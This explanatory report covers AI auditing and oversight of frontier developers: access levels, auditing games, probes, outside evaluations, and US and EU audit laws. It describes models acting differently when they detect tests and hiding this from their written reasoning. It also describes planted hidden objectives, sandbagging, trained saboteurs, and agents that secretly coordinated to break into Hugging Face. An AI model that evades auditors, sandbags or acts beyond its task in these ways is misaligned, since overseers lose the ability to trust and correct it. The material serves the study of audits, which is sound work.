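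Claude gave the well-known AI people grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale than it gave ordinary users, and estimated its chance of solving a problem 1.5 percentage points lower. Some individuals produced larger shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The team then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported less confidence in their own predicted behaviour than with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

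Auditors could once have spotted this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64 per cent of its reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models, whose answers still shifted, did so in under 3 per cent. The study shows that tests using made-up names and companies, as many do, can't reveal how a model treats a particular real person. The effects were small and the tasks narrow, so it does not show that a model would hide dangerous behaviour from an auditor.

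Nobody has a good remedy yet for models detecting that they are being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling everyday conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate problems that have not happened yet.

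### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for deeper access. An auditor who can only ask a model questions can prove it has a fault by finding a question that triggers it, but can't rule out other faults, because nobody can try every possible question.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can collect answers and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program does no better than chance, the model is probably not adapting to the user's politics, even on questions the auditor hasn't tried. If the program does better than chance, that doesn't show that the model is adapting,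 since the activations might encode the user's politics without affecting the answers.

With inside access, an auditor can also calculate which small changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, instead of guessing. An auditor who can train the model further can check whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Such information helped the audit of the hospital score, because the researchers knew what the software was built to predict.

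Companies have reasons to refuse auditors deeper access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product and could remove its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information. Even with ordinary API access, outsiders have worked out features of a model, extracted training text and trained cheaper imitations. When lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

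Cen and Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and leave open when an audit requires more. They point out that black-box access carries less risk than deeper access and gives auditors the same answers the system would give in practice. The second advantage is weaker if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

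Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. The company could run the auditors' analyses on its own servers, or let them work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts could bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in finance. These measures protect weights better than ideas, because an auditor can't unlearn a training method. But developers already run that risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. A harder problem is that some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, so they had a professional interest in access.

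Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. That is one argument for embedding evaluators in a company's offices.

### A hidden objective

When an audit finds no faults in a model, it is hard to know whether the model has none or the auditors missed them. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one team train a fault into a model, which auditors then try to find without being told what it is.

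Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these flaws and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to write whatever a reward model would score highly. To win, auditors had to find this objective, and noticing individual behaviors such as adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

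Four teams took part. The three that could inspect the weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only API access did not. On its own, this result is weak evidence that auditors need deeper access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The game also doesn't show how much seeing the weights helped compared with seeing the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier versions depended heavily on the data.

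Auditors can fail even with extensive access to a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that hid some of their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they were allowed to train the models.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, so researchers can measure how often a method works. Agents can also help auditors keep up with new models. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of attempts. At that rate, 22 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one right answer, but someone still has to pick it out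 from about 19 wrong ones. When a further process combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had developed the agent using this game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic tested two other agents on narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and revealed seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts.

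The 2026 tool for reading activations gave clearer evidence that access to a model's internals can help an auditor. Without access to the training data, an agent with the tool won the hidden-objective game 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did worse with more access. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented Oxford study, did better than agents that could search all the training data, because those with full access mostly looked in the later stages.

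One planted objective is a narrow basis for comparing methods, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

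| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote passages for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifted the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

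The most effective tools didn't need access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which do, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. For example, the honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent believed them enough to pursue them.

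This result weakens the claim that auditors always need white-box access, but it doesn't show that public access is enough. Most chatbots don't let a user give them raw text to continue or have them write the user's side of a conversation, so a company would still have to grant the auditor extra access. In addition, the behaviours were planted by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than faults that arise on their own.

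Auditing agents still need people to check their work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor with two hours to read its results classified all five correctly. The automated reports alone identified only one saboteur. Petri had detected the other two in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised the results. The task was easier because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide.

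Developers now include automated audits in their reports on new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI auditor put the model through 16 scenarios, 20 times each, to check for behaviour such as rigging a test that decided whether the model stayed in use. Twenty runs can miss frequent violations, since a model that breaks the rules in 14 per cent of runs of a scenario has about a 5 per cent chance of breaking none in 20.

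### Trading access for data and computing power

The auditing games mostly compare tools and levels of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor could make up for a lack of access with more data or computing power. In their experiments, the auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to do the audit. They varied how many questions the auditor could ask, how large the probe was and how far into the audited model its access reached. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, so access can extend back from the final answer, one layer at a time, towards the input.

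For two of the three tasks, they measured success with a score called AUROC. Take one lie and one honest reply at random, and ask whether the probe rates the lie as more suspicious. AUROC is the share of such pairs that it gets right:

AUROC = (pairs in which the lie scores higher + half of any ties) / (all pairs).

If a probe gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest replies scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a lie and an honest reply. The probe scores the lie higher in eight of them, all except the 0.4 lie and the 0.6 honest reply, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect probe gives 1.

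The first task was to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between two groups' average results, in small yes-or-no models. The researchers trained 1,650 of these models on artificial data to produce a wide range of gaps. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which already contain the information needed to estimate it. On this evidence, an auditor of a hiring tool should usually ask for more applicants' records before asking for the tool's internals.

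**Manipulated answers.** Next, the auditor had to detect when a dishonest developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. When the probe was given only the final yes or no, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of questions or the size of the probe, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over different amounts of data and computing power, the AUROC rose to about 0.58 when the probe had access to the numerical score behind the answer, and to about 0.69 when it had access to every layer. Asking more questions helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

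The last task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had said whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive, which the probe could not see. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

| What the probe could see | AUROC, 100 transcripts | AUROC, 3,000 transcripts |
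|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer raised the average score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the benefit of access varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so full access could add much more on the Mistral model.

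A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still give an auditor many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes performed close to chance on two of the models. More training data often worsened performance on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes had learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. An auditor who tested such a probe only on familiar lies would badly overestimate how well it detects others.

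### How far the small models can be trusted

The models in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, so the researchers could train thousands of them, know the correct answer for each and change one resource at a time. Nobody could do this with a commercial language model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the most useful resource depends on the question. The reasoning should also apply to larger models, because a fairness gap always concerns outputs, and an auditor can learn little from a final answer alone about which input produced it.

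The exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to audits of frontier models. The largest probes had 200,000 parameters, over 200 times as many as the models they examined, whereas an outside auditor's tools will be tiny compared with a frontier model. A hundred questions also cover far more of the behavior of a model with five inputs than of one that accepts any text. The lie experiment is closer to real audits, but it covers one task and relies on transcripts from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, instead of setting one level of access for all audits.

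### Protection for outside testers

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which a safety test may require. If an auditor does this without the company's agreement, the company can close the auditor's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. It suggested that universities or non-profits could help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers.

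*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, called for standard fault reports, a programme at each developer to receive them and a shared system for passing them on, because a fault in one company's model often affects other companies' models.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Several had long promised not to sue people who look for ordinary security holes, but those promises often did not cover tests for bias or harmful answers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its chapter on safety and security, which commits them not to retaliate in court or by technical means against independent evaluators of their riskiest models, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. Meta refused to sign. The commitment appears in a passage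 about evaluators given access by the developer, so it may not protect someone who tests a public chatbot uninvited.

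## Outside audits of the leading AI developers, 2023–2026

Frontier developers mostly decide whether outsiders may test an unreleased model or read internal records. Since 2023 they have invited a small group of specialist testers, at first to examine single models shortly before release and later to examine the companies' safety practices. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028.

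### Tests before release

In early 2023 the team now called METR tested whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. It could not, but OpenAI improved the model afterwards and the testers never saw the released version. METR became an independent non-profit that December. In 2025 Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 that often did so in tests. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the fault before release. The British government has been building its own testing team since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

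A company can still fix faults easily before it releases a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that tests by the British institute and its American counterpart found problems that developers dealt with before release. But the testers depend on the company to give them enough time and the right version of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the British institute could not check whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the testers' findings.

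Even a thorough test of this kind covers only a model that is about to be released. METR warned in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous earlier, for example while the company's own staff are using it. Much of METR's later work has therefore concerned what happens inside the companies. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in this pilot assessment. METR still tests models before release, and published a test of Claude Opus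 5.5 in September 2026.

### Why a safe model is not enough

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of frontier developers. In its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and 47 co-authors argue that an auditor should examine the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company.

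An audit can miss risks in several ways. An auditor may examine the public chatbot while the company's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Two parts that are each safe may be dangerous together, as when a program splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps for a model to carry out. A company may also guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

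The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Records of hardware use can reveal work the company didn't declare. If a company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a quarter but its declared projects account for 9.4 million, the auditor would have to find out whether the other 600,000 hours went to routine experiments or an undisclosed training run. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures when a deadline is close.

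### Four levels of assurance

No company will open everything to every auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. The levels do not grade the company, so a high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor still has to assume | Estimated cost |
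|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
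| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; tests of the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

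A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure for that model. A level 3 auditor could say that the company had not carried out any secret training run above an agreed size. A level 4 audit is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying hard to cheat, which might be necessary if the United States and China ever agreed on limits and each had to check the other.

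The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when it was published. Its authors acknowledge that the cost estimates are rough, and many of them work for organisations that sell, carry out or promote this kind of assessment. Readers of an audit report can still use the levels to look up what the auditor took on trust. More access does not guarantee more confidence, though, since the auditors in some of the games with planted faults had deep access and still failed.

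Secrecy is an obstacle at every level. The company wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the company can't train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation has to protect both. AVERI tried this in a pilot with Google DeepMind, whose staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Anthropic and the British institute had already tested similar technology, in which a sealed part of a chip runs the evaluation, but only on small systems that no customer used.

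### Whether companies act on the findings

Even accurate findings don't make models safer if companies ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to such findings. Stephen Casper, who had led the 2024 paper calling for deeper access, and three colleagues collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down to those that called for a response.

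| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate response on record | 154 (86%) |

A measure counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that it had taken the measure because of the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings drew such a response. Governments did little more, as the researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

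A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded, so the figure of 86 per cent is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The repairs before release that Brundage and colleagues mention could easily be missing from the count for this reason. Companies may also have retired some of the models before the reports came out. The study does show that an outsider usually can't tell whether a company acted, which is a serious weakness in a practice meant to hold companies to account.

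Other industries have formal rules for what happens after an audit finds a fault. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies would respond more consistently if they had set procedures for replying to a finding, fixing the fault and having the repair checked. The EU already requires some of this of very large online platforms, which must reply in writing to their auditor's recommendations within a month.

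### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

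Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices at the end of July, expecting to stay two days. They told the company they had questions about how it had put the data together, and it invited them back for two days in early August. When they said in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. After six days in all, they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

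The investigation covered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI ran its own inquiry, or the company's plans to prevent another breach. The investigators could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so they could study what it had done but not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

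OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. For instance, METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, and METR paraphrased others. METR begins its reports by stating whether the company removed information that mattered to the conclusions. In this case, METR stated that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted it. Such a statement is a sensible safeguard because it can alert readers to an important omission without revealing what was removed, but it can't account for material that the investigators never saw.

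METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also depends on companies to invite it in. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh this concern.

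No such right existed, and the breach did not even have to be reported. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, it defines them so narrowly that this one did not qualify. In July METR had called for a more regular system, in which companies log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

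### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models, citing the breach as one of two reasons. He argued that outsiders would have to verify any slowdown, and therefore proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both the finished models and the methods used to train them. Anthropic promised to provide this access whether or not its competitors did.

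The proposal would solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. People who work in the building every day can follow a decision as the company makes it and don't have to agree on seven questions in advance. They can also talk to staff, as the auditor Maurice Chiodo recommends.

But Chiodo also thinks that auditors who share an office with the staff and go for Friday drinks with them will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei had pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but after the financial crisis of 2008 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Bank supervisors also work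 for the state and can use its powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators need the company's permission to work there.

The other objection concerns what the evaluators may publish. Under Amodei's terms they can publish their findings, but Anthropic can remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. It can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would be dangerous. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the category of proprietary information is broad enough to allow many redactions of that kind. Brundage and colleagues suggest an outside referee for disagreements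 about access, and a referee could also settle disputes over individual passages.

Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now wanted a law to require them, along with testing and auditing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has also proposed that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. This would deal with capture through money but not through friendship. Rotating evaluators between companies might help with the latter, but companies would lose people who had just learned how they work.

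### What Illinois will audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the result. The law calls this auditor a third party, but the developer hires the auditor, so the audits are contracted audits like those of platforms in Europe.

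The Illinois audit checks whether developers comply, not whether their models are safe. Both *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe it as an audit of compliance. Much of what a developer must comply with is its own plan, because each developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). According to the bill's official summary, the framework must cover subjects including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

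A company could therefore pass by following a weak plan perfectly. A developer that promised two rounds of outside tests but ran only one would break its plan, even if a competitor kept to its own by promising and running a single round. This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write promises so vague that nobody could show a breach. An auditor can't report that a model crossed a threshold if the company never set one, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the existing frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't always make clear who has the authority to decide.

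There is still a practical case for starting with compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but until 2028 the public mostly has to rely on the company's own account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditors' reports would also show the state which frameworks were too vague to audit.

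Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, whereas a platform that breaks the EU's Digital Services Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its turnover. A developer may worry more about bad publicity from a published summary than about the fine.

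### The EU code, the federal bills and the White House accord

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to having qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. The code's second draft already included external evaluation. Under the final version, signatories may skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter. Companies that don't sign the code must still show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

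Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than Illinois, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Because the companies could not ask them to leave, these evaluators would be much more like bank supervisors than the evaluators at Anthropic are.

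The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary AI safety accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord did not say when the companies had to carry it out, but the government announced dates on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of the month each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical controls.

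The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for those controls and have until 31 January 2027 to put them in place, so an auditor hired on time could start a month before there are any standards to audit against. A committee of independent board members is supposed to meet by the same date to review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

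## Who may call themselves an AI auditor, 2021–2026

The companies that signed the White House accord must each hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, but no federal law sets qualifications for these auditors. Anyone can sell an AI audit without the kind of state licence that an American accountant needs to sign an audit of a company's accounts. Professional bodies have begun to offer credentials, and California will require some auditors to register from 2029.

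### The people and their tools

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or directly related to audits, then surveyed 152 practitioners. Academics and journalists mostly choose their own targets and publish what they find. Campaign groups do the same with a particular remedy in mind. Specialist firms such as ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI earn their income from contracts, as do the accounting firms that audit Europe's large platforms.

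These groups trained in different places and share few methods. In the 2022 survey, 62 per cent of practitioners used existing tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7 per cent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. A customer who gets quotes from two auditors may therefore be comparing two different services. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended that governments require independent audits against clear standards, and that the auditors themselves be evaluated and perhaps accredited.

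In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, from software to checklists, and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build such tools. The catalogue lists some tools under more than one stage of an audit.

| Stage of the audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Measuring performance | 116 | AI Fairness 360 |
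| Finding harms | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Collecting data without the owner's help | 42 | Selenium, which controls a web browser |
| Winning change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
| Getting access through the owner | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Explaining the results | 2 | Google's Facets |

The largest group of tools is less useful than its size suggests, because it includes 75 statements of principle and only 8 per cent of its tools come with code or data. Companies built three-quarters of the tools that give auditors access through a system's owner, and these tools let the owner control what auditors see. One auditor at a campaign group complained that companies usually give access to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

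A count of tools is a crude measure of need, since one good incident database can serve every auditor. But the interviewees described the same gaps, and many had built their own tools to fill them. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and searched mainly in English. Their catalogue ends in September 2023, so it omits the AI agents that now audit language models. Those agents have mostly added to the already large supply of testing tools.

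### What the credentials check

When a company advertises an AI certificate, the examiner has usually assessed how the company manages AI rather than the model itself. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on the public, and keep improving its procedures. A maker of hiring software could hold the certificate even if its product had an impact ratio of 0.5, meaning it selected one group at half the rate of the most-selected group. The examiner would check whether the company looks for such gaps and handles them by its own rules, but the standard sets no minimum ratio.

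ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the firms that issue these certificates. A national accreditation body can use it to check that a firm's examiners know enough about AI and are impartial. The other schemes concern individual auditors or the profession as a whole.

| Scheme | Who or what it covers | What it checks or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that builds or uses AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records |
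| ISO/IEC 42006 | A firm that certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Its examiners' competence, its impartiality and how it plans an audit |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit credential (2025) | A person who already holds an auditing qualification | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit methods, through an exam |
| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | People who join | Shared standards and good practice; membership is not a licence |
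| UK roadmap for third-party AI assurance (September 2025) | The British market for AI assurance | A voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills, as steps towards certifying professionals |

The British government considered accrediting firms or certifying their methods, but judged that certifying or registering people was a more promising first step because the technical standards were still immature. An exam can show that someone knows how an audit should work, but it doesn't assure readers that the audits that person has done were any good.

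### California's registry

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, citing concerns raised by "recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The stricter law, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

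A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For example, California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so an audit of whether an operator's protocol works would probably count. *Gender Shades* would not, because it measured error rates and did not assess compliance with a law. Most academics and journalists can therefore keep calling their work an audit.

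The act does not make clear who its ban covers. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, this could include a company's own compliance staff or a reporter working from leaked documents. The agency can issue regulations to settle the point and has two years to do so.

Registering will be more like being listed in a directory than getting a licence. An auditor must submit contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it can black out trade secrets. The act requires no exam or minimum experience. It requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but a client would normally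 find out that a team lacks them only after hiring it.

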